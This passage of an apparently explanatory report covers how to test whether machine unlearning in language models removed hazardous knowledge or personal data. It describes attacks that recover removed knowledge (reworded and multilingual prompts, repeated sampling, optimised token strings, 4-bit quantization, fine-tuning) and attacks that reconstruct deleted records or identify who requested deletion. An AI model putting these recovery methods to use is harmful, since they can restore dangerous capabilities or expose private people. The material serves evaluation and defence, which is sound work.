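| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 29.4 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 4.3 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | −5.4 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | −29.9 | 84.3% |
| Base model | not reported | not reported | not reported | 87.5% |

Forget quality is a p-value, so a score of 0.999 means only that the test found no difference, not that removal was nearly perfect. With 40 questions, the test would miss all but large differences. Some of the knowledge clearly survived. Under attack, the NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how the parents of an invented author, Nikolai Abilov, had influenced his writing.

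The success rates are much less certain. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model outputs that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his surname. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the automatic check had misjudged three. Two of the seven replies it had counted as leaks were false, including one that described a florist and a game developer as an architect and a journalist.

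Gupta and colleagues report no success rate for a reference model, so it is unknown how much of the 72.8% comes from guessing or scoring errors. NPO's recovery fraction would be 78% if the reference model scored 20%, and 47% if it scored 60%.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearned models with a retrained model by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions that the unlearned models had got wrong. On one benchmark, the unlearned models then answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On another, the figures were 9% and 7%, so most of the apparent leakage there was chance.

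An attack's success depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. In the Microsoft and UMass study, multiple-choice prompts succeeded in as few as 45% of trials, while asking the RMU model to complete a text succeeded in 95%. The questions that leaked under one unlearning method were only weakly related to those that leaked under another, so it is not enough to test a model with prompts that worked on someone else's.

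Plain translations into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, but the researchers counted leaks by word overlap with the right answer, using a threshold they had not checked against human judgment. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions that reach a fact through several steps often recover more than direct ones.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with simple rewordings of WMDP's biology questions. Adding unrelated filler text in another language before the question raised the score of a model unlearned with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the base model's 66.5%. Scores for RMU and the other methods barely changed. Since a little fine-tuning undoes RMU, resistance to prompts is weak evidence that a method has removed the knowledge.

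A reasonable prompt test, inferred from these studies, includes direct and indirect questions, several answer formats, other languages, false claims of authority and an automated attacker that learns from its failures. The tester should also run the same prompts on the base and reference models, and have people check a random sample of the scores.

### Asking more than once

Most benchmarks make the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and an answer that is unlikely in one reply may well turn up in a hundred. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the most revealing of *k* replies:

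$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

where *S_j* is the score of reply *j*, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one. They generate *n* = 200 replies to each question and average over every possible group of *k*. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, and *c* of them leak, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of the 200 replies leak, leak@1 is 1%, leak@16 is 15% and leak@128 is 87%.

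The next table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 20 *TOFU* authors. The score is the share of questions for which at least one reply implied the right answer, according to a separate language model. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods, and RULE is the paper's own.

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
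| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

NPO's leakage rises steeply with repeated sampling, and Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the reference model's leakage rises almost as steeply. Over 128 samples, it had many chances to guess correctly, and the scorer had as many chances to make a mistake. One example in the paper asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never trained on the article gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

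The recovery fraction separates the two effects. For NPO it is 31% with one reply and 47% with 128, so testing with a single reply understates the leakage, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw scores. Repeated sampling can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in a single reply, but leaked more than BLUR-NPO over 128 replies.

RULE samples replies during unlearning and, when one leaks knowledge meant to be removed, adds it to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is far below the reference model's 0.622, which is a little suspicious. A model that gives the right answer much less often than a model without the knowledge would has probably learned to avoid that answer, and may still contain it. It needs a relearning test before anyone calls the knowledge removed.

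The sampling settings mattered too, especially top-p, which restricts the model's choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. With *p* at 0.2, leakage on *TOFU* barely changed as the researchers sampled more replies. A company that controls this setting can use it to reduce leaks, but anyone who downloads the weights can change it. Testers should use the most permissive settings a user can choose and sample as many replies as the service's limits allow.

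Developers should avoid four-option questions when testing by repeated sampling, because a model that picks at random has a 94% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten tries.

### Prompts that might contain the answers

An attacker with access to the weights can also have software search for a string of tokens that makes the model answer. Łucki and colleagues used a 100-token string of this kind to raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues doubt that this shows the knowledge was still there, since the string might have supplied the answers itself. The model has about 32,000 possible tokens, so the string can carry

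$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\text{ bits}$$

Each four-option answer takes two bits, and the attack got about 55% of roughly 1,300 questions right, which comes to

$$1{,}300\times2\times0.55\approx1{,}430\text{ bits}$$

The second figure is too high, if anything, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right.

This calculation shows only that the string could have held the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits, and was not given the other 1,290 or so answers. Some information about them could have come from the base model, because the search favoured strings that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the base model's. Otherwise, the most plausible source of correct answers to unseen questions is the unlearned model itself.

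A follow-up experiment by Feng and colleagues is better evidence for their concern. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to search for a string that worked on that model. Putting the same string before the questions raised the original Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had never been through unlearning, so a higher score after an optimised prompt doesn't by itself show hidden knowledge.

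The experiment does not establish what the string did. The search ran on a model that had memorised the whole test, so it had access to answers that the attack on the unlearned model did not. The string might also have made the small Llama better at multiple-choice questions in general. Running the same search on a copy that had not memorised the test would help distinguish these explanations.

Answer format also affects the score. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Testers should therefore try each optimised prompt on the reference model and report scores for both formats.

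For longer passages, developers can also use the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of the recovered text by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. If a ten-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the model must have supplied most of it. A high ratio is strong evidence of memorisation, but a low one does not rule it out.

### Compressed copies

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization. It can bring back unlearned text without any training or clever prompts, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, discovered. In a simple version, each block of weights is rounded to multiples of a step

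$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where *N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 7. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to different values and it survives. Unlearning usually makes small changes, to protect the model's other abilities, so the 4-bit copies of the base and unlearned models can end up nearly the same.

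Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested methods that combine gradient ascent or NPO with a retain term, which preserves performance on the retain set. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. The next table shows how closely models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text, with 100 meaning an exact match. The retain term used in the table keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the base model's.

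| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

When the unlearned model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, the recovery fraction is 86% for gradient ascent and 80% for negative preference optimisation (NPO). Unlike fine-tuning or an optimised prompt, which might supply the missing text, rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so the recovered text must still have been in the unlearned weights.

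Later work mostly confirms the problem but shows that it depends on the unlearning method. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found a smaller increase on news articles, from about 13% to 54%. It attributes the failure to unlearning that works only when the weights stay very close to their final values, so a small change undoes it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose effect persisted after 4-bit compression on both news and books.

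*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model unlearned with its method scored 24.4% on WMDP at full precision and 26.3% when compressed to 4 bits before unlearning. Compressing the model after unlearning gave slightly worse results.

Some remedies have drawbacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used larger training steps on the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. With gradient ascent, this cut the 4-bit model's score on the forget set from 75.6 to 16.4, but its score on the retain set also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) recommends unlearning through LoRA, but Hu and colleagues suspect that unlearning done this way is easier to reverse by fine-tuning. A developer who uses LoRA to help unlearning survive compression should therefore repeat the relearning test.

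*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) offers a quick preliminary check called the bin-change fraction, the share of altered weights that still differ from the originals after rounding. A fraction near zero means compression will undo the unlearning, but a high one doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, so the developer still has to test every compressed version it serves or publishes with the held-out questions. If the weights are open, it should also test the common 4-bit formats, because other people will probably make those copies.

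### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for unknown prompts

No tester can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, suggest borrowing the engineering principle that a building must withstand heavier loads than it is expected to carry. Fine-tuning is the heavier load because it can change a model's weights, while a prompt can only draw out what fixed weights will produce. A model that withstands fine-tuning should therefore withstand most prompts, including ones nobody has thought of.

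One study compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks on 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by one of eight methods. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that the researchers defending the models had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

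The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology for some of the best versions. Tampering includes fine-tuning, deleting weights and altering activations.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |

Fine-tuning does not give a guaranteed upper limit, because it did worse than the institute's attack on five models, and the best prompt attack on the base model beat every form of tampering. The evidence is also limited to one model family and to attacks of at most 16 training steps, far fewer than a thorough sweep would use. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned on biology papers without a reference model, so some of the recovered accuracy may be new learning.

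Failing the fine-tuning test doesn't prove that a prompt can recover the removed knowledge. Tampering raised the circuit-breaking model's score by 40 points, while the best prompt attack raised it by two. A company that hosts such a model could still defend a narrow claim about what users can get by prompting if its prompt and sampling tests support it. The claim would no longer hold if the company offered fine-tuning or released the weights.

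## Checking that one person's data is gone

In case A, the company's promise limits an average over 400 questions, so the model can still give a few virology answers without breaking it. In case B, Ms Varga wants an address, a phone number and details of an illness deleted, and the deletion has failed if the assistant gives even one of them to a stranger.

Testing can also establish less when there are so few facts to ask about. If testers ask for her phone number 1,000 times and never get it, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the assistant gives it in fewer than about 0.3% of replies to those prompts, so someone who asked 10,000 times might still get it.

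The fact that a company used someone's data can also be private. If a debt adviser or an HIV clinic had trained the assistant, anyone who could tell that Ms Varga's conversations were in the training data would learn something sensitive about her, even without extracting any of the text.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learned from than other texts of the same kind. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, use a simple version:

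1. Calculate the model's loss on the record, which is the average of −log *p* over its tokens. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well.
2. Divide this by the loss of the same model before fine-tuning, because some texts are easy for any model.
3. Do the same for comparison records that the developer never used in fine-tuning.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

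Suppose the model had a loss of 2.0 on one of Ms Varga's conversations before fine-tuning, and the assistant has a loss of 1.2 on it. The score is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. If conversations the company never used score around 0.9, hers was probably in the training data.

The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. At 0.5 the scores don't distinguish the groups, and at 0 or 1 they separate them perfectly. Many evaluators therefore treat an AUC near 0.5 after unlearning as a sign that the model has forgotten the records.

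An AUC of 0.5 is weak evidence that a person's data is gone, partly because it describes only one detector, and a better one might succeed. The AUC is also an average, so it can be 0.5 even when the detector can still identify a few unusual records. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) therefore audits the most vulnerable records in the training set. For a single person, the result on those records matters more than the average, because her records may well be the unusual ones.

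A model can also pass the membership test while its internal activations still differ from those of a retrained model. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) tested four methods for unlearning between 1% and 10% of the records in ten tables of data, such as credit applications. On average, all four methods passed the membership test. But the activations matched those of a retrained model less closely for deleted records than for retained ones. This gap was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of method and deletion size. The differences were small, the networks were also small, and the differences wouldn't let anyone recover a detail such as an address. In models trained on photographs of faces, a related measure detected traces of individual identities that no tested method removed.

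The membership test can also give a false positive. On one of the ten tables, a model retrained without the deleted records had a membership score of 0.70. An auditor who didn't know how the model was made would have concluded that it still held the data.

### Three criteria that a model has to meet together

Gulati and Wunder examined this problem in language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 records, 200 of which were the forget set. The records came from ArxivMIA, a collection of scientific abstracts, or BookMIA, a collection of book passages. They then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set to make a reference model, which should have an AUC near 0.5.

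The AUC on the abstracts was close to the expected 0.5, at 0.47 for both reference models. On the books it was 0.12 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, although neither reference model had been fine-tuned on the deleted passages. The comparison group was the likely cause. BookMIA's labels separate books that were probably in a model's original training data from books that probably weren't, so the test was comparing two different kinds of book. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted passages with unused ones from the same source, Qwen's AUC rose to 0.52. They did not repeat this check for Llama.

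An evaluator should therefore run the membership test on a retrained model first, and use it on an unlearned model only if the retrained one scores near chance. Gulati and Wunder accept anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The unlearned model then has to meet three criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Membership | The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Targeted shift | Loss on the forget set moves at least half as far as retraining moves it, and loss on the retain set moves by no more than 20% of that distance |
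| Usefulness | Perplexity rises by no more than 10% on the retain set and on unseen text |

For the second criterion, they calculate

$$\text{shift}(P)=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-L_{\text{before}}(P)}{L_{\text{reference}}(\text{forget})-L_{\text{before}}(\text{forget})}$$

where *L* is a model's loss, "before" marks the model after fine-tuning on all 1,000 records but before unlearning, and *P* is either the forget set or the retain set. Suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 1.2 to 2.0, and unlearning raises it to 1.7. The shift is 0.5/0.8, or 63%, which is enough. If the loss on the retain set rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the shift there is 12.5%, which is also acceptable. But perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it has gone up by 10.5% and the model narrowly fails the third criterion.

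On the abstracts with Llama, the retrained model met all three criteria in each of three runs. None of the approximate methods did so at any tested setting. The methods were gradient ascent alternating with training on the retain set, NPO with retain-set training, and SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the old model on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set.

The results for gradient ascent show why developers need to apply the criteria together. At four of its seven stronger settings, the average AUC was close to chance, but perplexity on the retain set had risen at least twelvefold. The test could not distinguish training data from other text because the model could no longer predict text. Averages over several runs were also misleading. At a gentler setting, the averages satisfied the second and third criteria, but only one of the three models satisfied both, and none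 passed the membership test. A company therefore needs to test the particular model it deploys.

Routine model updates can also look like deletion. Further training on 200 new abstracts, with nothing deleted, shifted the loss on the forget set 13% as far as retraining did.

These results cover two small models fine-tuned with LoRA, and the conclusion about approximate methods comes from only one combination of model and data. Gulati and Wunder set the thresholds by judgment and ran each method for at most 100 updates. Other settings might pass, but a company that wants to rely on one would have to show that it passes.

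### Hiding batches and guessing which ones were there

Gulati and Wunder's test judges a finished model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit the procedure that produces it, by estimating the number ε. For every set *S* of possible resulting models, ε has to satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference}\in S]$$

and the same with the two models swapped. At ε = 0, nobody can tell unlearning from training without the data. At ε = 0.1, an outcome that occurs 10% of the time with the reference model can occur at most 11% of the time with the unlearned one. At ε = 1 the limit is 27%, and at ε = 3 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

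The audit finds a lower bound on ε:

1. Divide some data into batches, and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then unlearn those batches.
3. Give the auditor the unlearned model. The auditor guesses which batches were chosen and may abstain on the doubtful ones.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and count the correct guesses.

In the smallest version there are two batches, and the auditor has to say which one the model learned and then unlearned. If the procedure satisfies ε, both possible results lie within ε of the reference model, and therefore within 2ε of each other. This limits the hit rate *h*, so that

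$$\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$$

A hit rate of 50% gives a bound of zero, and 90% gives 1.1. An auditor who was right in 90 of 100 runs may have been partly lucky. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least about 84%, which lowers the bound to about 0.8.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues hid far more than two batches. In one experiment, they used 4,500 small images, each its own batch, and guessed on 3,000 of them. With that many guesses, being right much more than half the time is very unlikely by chance, so the bound can become very large.

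| Method | Bound on ε, images | Bound on ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, then retain-set training | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Retain-set training alone | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Hessian-based unlearning | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Model clipping | about 0 | not tested |

Model clipping, which limits the size of the weights and adds noise, has a mathematical guarantee. The Hessian-based method has one only for a simple class of problems that excludes neural networks, and it did worst of all on the images. A buyer who is offered "certified" unlearning should ask whether the proof covers the model in question.

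The table exaggerates the contrast with model clipping. The auditors tested that method with six large batches, and by their own formula even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3. Their guesses were no better than chance, which is still a good result for the method. But their guesses were also no better than chance when they set the method to guarantee only ε = 100,000, which is no protection. A low bound may therefore reflect a weak audit. The same may be true of the 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare, since relearning tests have repeatedly recovered text after gradient ascent.

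The audit suits case B fairly well, because the company can repeat its fine-tuning cheaply. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and ten to score them. At the earlier estimate of $30 per training pass, 60 single-pass runs would cost about $1,800, plus the cost of unlearning. The company would hide invented clients, so the result would apply to its unlearning method, not directly to Ms Varga's data.

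### How deletion can expose the person who asked for it

Deleting a record changes the model, and anyone who can measure the change may learn what the record was. The clearest case is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of someone's details. If β holds the weights before deletion and β′ the weights after retraining without record *x*, then

$$\beta-\beta'=\frac{e}{1-h}\,(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

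where *X* contains all the original records, *e* is the old model's error on the deleted one, and *h* measures how unusual that record is. Multiplying both sides by *X*ᵀ*X* gives *x* times a single unknown number. If the model includes a constant term, one entry of *x* is always 1, which reveals that number as well. An attacker without *X* can estimate *X*ᵀ*X* from similar data. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models, and extended the attack to other kinds of model.

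Language models have no such formula, but comparing the versions from before and after a deletion can also reveal the deleted data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented patient notes, then retrained it without some of them. Given details such as a patient's name and date of birth, an attacker could exactly complete none of the deleted notes using only the new model, 14% using only the old one, and 21% using both. The attacker doesn't need the old model itself, because token probabilities saved from earlier queries can be enough.

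Approximate unlearning leaves more of the deleted data recoverable than retraining does. In a test on news articles with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, *TRACE* reconstructed 51% of the deleted texts exactly after NPO, but only 5% after retraining. Some or all of that 5% may have come from the old model alone, because a search guided only by the old model recovered between 4% and 18% in a similar test. When the attacker could see token probabilities but not weights, recovery after NPO fell to 27.5%. In a test on a larger model, compressing the unlearned model to 4 bits gave no protection.

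Comparing the model's versions from before and after a deletion can also reveal who asked for it, even if neither version leaks text. Gulati and Wunder compared each record's loss before and after exact retraining, which separated deleted records from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. Such a detector is less reliable when deletions are rare. If it catches 95% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one record in 101 was deleted, about half of the records it flags were not deleted. Gulati and Wunder estimate that, at that deletion rate, between 37% and 79% of flagged records would be deleted ones.

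People who never asked for deletion may also be exposed. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that sorts records into unseen, deleted and retained. In a test on film reviews with a very small language model, the attack's overall F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) was 74% after retraining, and it identified retained records about as well as unseen and deleted ones.

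An attacker can identify the data a model has unlearned even without the original model. Mou, Deepak and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn a single question and answer, then tried to pick that question out of five (*FUMA*, published in 2025 as *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*). Using only the model's answers and probabilities, they were right about 23% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. With the weights, they were right 99% of the time. They also found the right question 90% of the time when searching through 2,878.

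The 99% accuracy depends on the unlearning method, which used LoRA for 600 passes over one question. The attack compares how strongly each question would change the LoRA matrices and the original weights. An attacker who knew only the overall size of the change picked correctly in about 40% of cases. Merging the LoRA matrices into the main weights before release would probably make the attack harder, but developers should test this before relying on it.

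A model's outputs alone can at least reveal that a developer has used unlearning on it. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained simple classifiers that detected unlearning with over 90% accuracy, even from replies to unrelated questions. But they tested models after removing hazardous knowledge, which is a much bigger change than removing 60 conversations.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that a company provide evidence of deletion by showing how much less probable the deleted text is under the new model than under the old one. But a large drop in probability may also reveal that the model was once trained on that person's text. None of eleven unlearning methods combined good evidence of deletion with forgetting, usefulness and resistance to such leaks.

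Their own remedy is to draft each reply with the old model and reject drafts that mention deleted content. In case B, the company would still be using a model trained on Ms Varga's records every day, with a filter on its output, so it could hardly claim to have deleted her data.

### The checks for Ms Varga, in order

The following sequence is an inference from these studies and from where companies usually keep text; no standard prescribes it. The searches come first because retraining on data that still contains a copy would teach the assistant the same facts again.

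1. **List the facts.** Write down her address, phone number and illness, with likely variants, such as the number without its country code or the name of a medicine that implies the illness.
2. **Search the training data for each fact as well as for her name.** A colleague may have pasted her address into another client's ticket, or the old assistant may have generated training examples from her conversations.
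3. **Search whatever the assistant reads when it answers.** This includes document indexes, caches and stored memories. An index may hold both the text and a numerical summary of it, and the company should delete both.
4. **Search the logs.** Chat logs, error reports and saved test outputs may repeat her details. If the company later fine-tunes on its logs, it will put them back into the assistant.
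5. **Retrain from the checkpoint saved before her records**, and keep a list of the files used. This list is better evidence of removal than any score, provided the searches were thorough.
6. **Ask for each fact many times, with document search switched on and then off.** If a fact appears only with search on, it is in an index and not in the weights.
7. **Run the membership test** against unused conversations of the same type, length and period, and look at her highest-risk conversation as well as the average.
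8. **Establish who could compare versions**, including anyone who saved token probabilities from the old assistant. Customers' fine-tuned copies need the same tests.

At step 6, the kind of fact determines what a correct answer means. A model is very unlikely to guess a full phone number, so the company should look again for a copy if the assistant gives the right one even once. An illness is easier to guess because many people share it, so testers should ask the same questions about invented clients of the same age and district. If the assistant names the illness as often for them as for the real client, it is guessing.

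Step 7 provides only weak evidence. With 60 of her conversations and 60 others, chance alone can move the AUC by about 0.10 in either direction, twice the tolerance that Gulati and Wunder allow. Chance could move it further still, because that estimate assumes the conversations are independent, and 60 conversations with one person are not. The test might catch a serious mistake, such as using the wrong checkpoint, but a good score adds little evidence beyond the list of files.

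If the company uses approximate unlearning until the retrained assistant is ready, it should also apply the three joint criteria, run a relearning test, and compare replies about Ms Varga with replies about invented people. If the assistant refuses or produces gibberish only when her name comes up, that reveals that the company once held her data.

To repeat the test after every update, as it promised, the company would have to keep the list from step 1, which contains exactly what she asked it to delete. For her phone number and address, it could keep only keyed hashes, which are codes that nobody can recompute without a secret key, and check new training data and outputs against them. But these codes would probably still count as personal data, and they would not work for a loosely worded description of an illness. A cleaner solution is to add a few invented clients to the fine-tuning data,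 delete them along with the real ones, and repeat the test on the invented ones. The company would then have to change its claim to say that the repeated tests use invented records.

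## Deciding on release and keeping the removal in force

After testing, the company in case A has to decide whether to publish its weights, and the company in case B has to decide whether its retrained assistant can replace the old one. By then the work has cost money and customers are waiting, so people will be tempted to excuse a score slightly over the limit. Deciding in a fixed order makes such a score harder to excuse. The order below is inferred from published frameworks and reviews, and no standard prescribes it.

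1. Write down the pass mark before testing, including what will happen if the result is unclear.
2. Freeze the version that users will get, and test that version.
3. Have people outside the unlearning team repeat the strongest attacks and try their own.
4. Compare the results with the pass mark and decide.
5. Record the results, the decision and the reasons, including the attacks that succeeded.

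To freeze a version, a developer needs a way to tell it from other versions. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, changes if even one weight changes. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise signing model files cryptographically so recipients can check that they have the original. A developer should record a hash for every file it tests, including compressed copies, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish which file it is. For a hosted model, the version also includes the filters, the standing instructions and any documents the model can search.

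OpenAI ran its worst-case tests of gpt-oss on a near-final checkpoint, which Wallace and colleagues describe as similar in capability to the final model. This shortcut is reasonable for measuring general ability but risky for testing unlearning, because a few dozen more training steps can restore the removed knowledge.

OpenAI also let outsiders review its plans for those tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR examined the method but did not repeat the experiments, and it could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. Its urgent requests included clear criteria for OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and still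 counted as below "High", so outsiders can't tell how much better a model would have to perform to reach it. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds, or at least give them to outside reviewers before testing begins.

For the third step, the second team needs the weights of the unlearned, base and reference models, the freedom to choose its own settings, and some questions that the unlearning team has never seen. A review of the method is useful but does not complete this step on its own.

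### Three ways to set a pass mark

There is no generally agreed pass mark for resistance to relearning. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a modified model could do. A developer therefore has to choose and defend a pass mark. The main candidates are matching a reference model, the resources needed to recover the removed knowledge, and the risk added to what public models already pose.

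Equality means that, after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model does no better on the held-out facts than a model that never learned them. This suits personal data, because a model trained without someone's records is what the person asked for. No test of finite length can establish exact equality, so the developer has to allow a tolerance, such as the 10% recovery fraction in case A. It can then calculate

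$$G=(s_{\text{unlearned}}-s_{\text{reference}})-0.1\,(s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{reference}})$$

where each *s* is a score after the same attack. *G* is the number of points by which the unlearned model exceeds its limit. The model passes if the whole 95% interval for *G* lies below zero and fails if the whole interval lies above. Otherwise the result is unclear and the developer needs more questions. Counting an unclear result as a pass would reward developers for writing short tests.

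For hazardous knowledge, equality is not enough, because an attacker may be able to teach the model the subject anyway.

A pass mark based on cost sets the minimum an attacker should have to spend to recover the removed knowledge. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) provides a precedent from prompt testing by reporting the cost of finding universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that unlock more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost about $58 on one leading model and $278 on another. On two others, the search had found none after more than $14,200 in spending.

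Developers can easily compare the cost of recovering removed knowledge with an attacker's budget. But a failed search shows only what that search cost, and a better one might cost less. If the weights are open, only the first team to succeed bears the cost, because others can reuse its result. Computing also gets cheaper, so a developer should state the cost in GPU-hours as well as dollars.

The third approach compares a model with those already public. This is sensible in principle, since a model that offers an attacker nothing new does little harm, and Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much testing a release needs. But the standard can drift. If every developer may exceed the best public model by three points, then after ten releases the best public model could be 30 points more capable without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should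 consider absolute risk too. A developer could also compare its model with those that were public on a fixed date. In either case, it has to give the public models the same fine-tuning as its own.

This comparison also can't support a claim about removal, because a model can pass it with all its knowledge intact. The best choice for personal data is therefore equality with a reference model. For hazardous knowledge in open weights, a developer should require both equality with a reference model and a limit on the score an attacker can reach with stated resources. The developer can use the comparison with public models to explain how much the result matters. These recommendations are inferences, though Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't add safeguards later.

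### Testing the model an attacker could make

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is the best-documented precedent for judging an open model by what others could train it to do. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology, using a web browser, public question sets (including WMDP), internal data, and laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors for it to find. For computer security, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

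On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It still scored below human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The security training made little difference. On simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on a few hundred puzzles was unlikely to fix.

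OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, but Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had removed. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further. Anyone claiming that knowledge is gone would need to try this attack.

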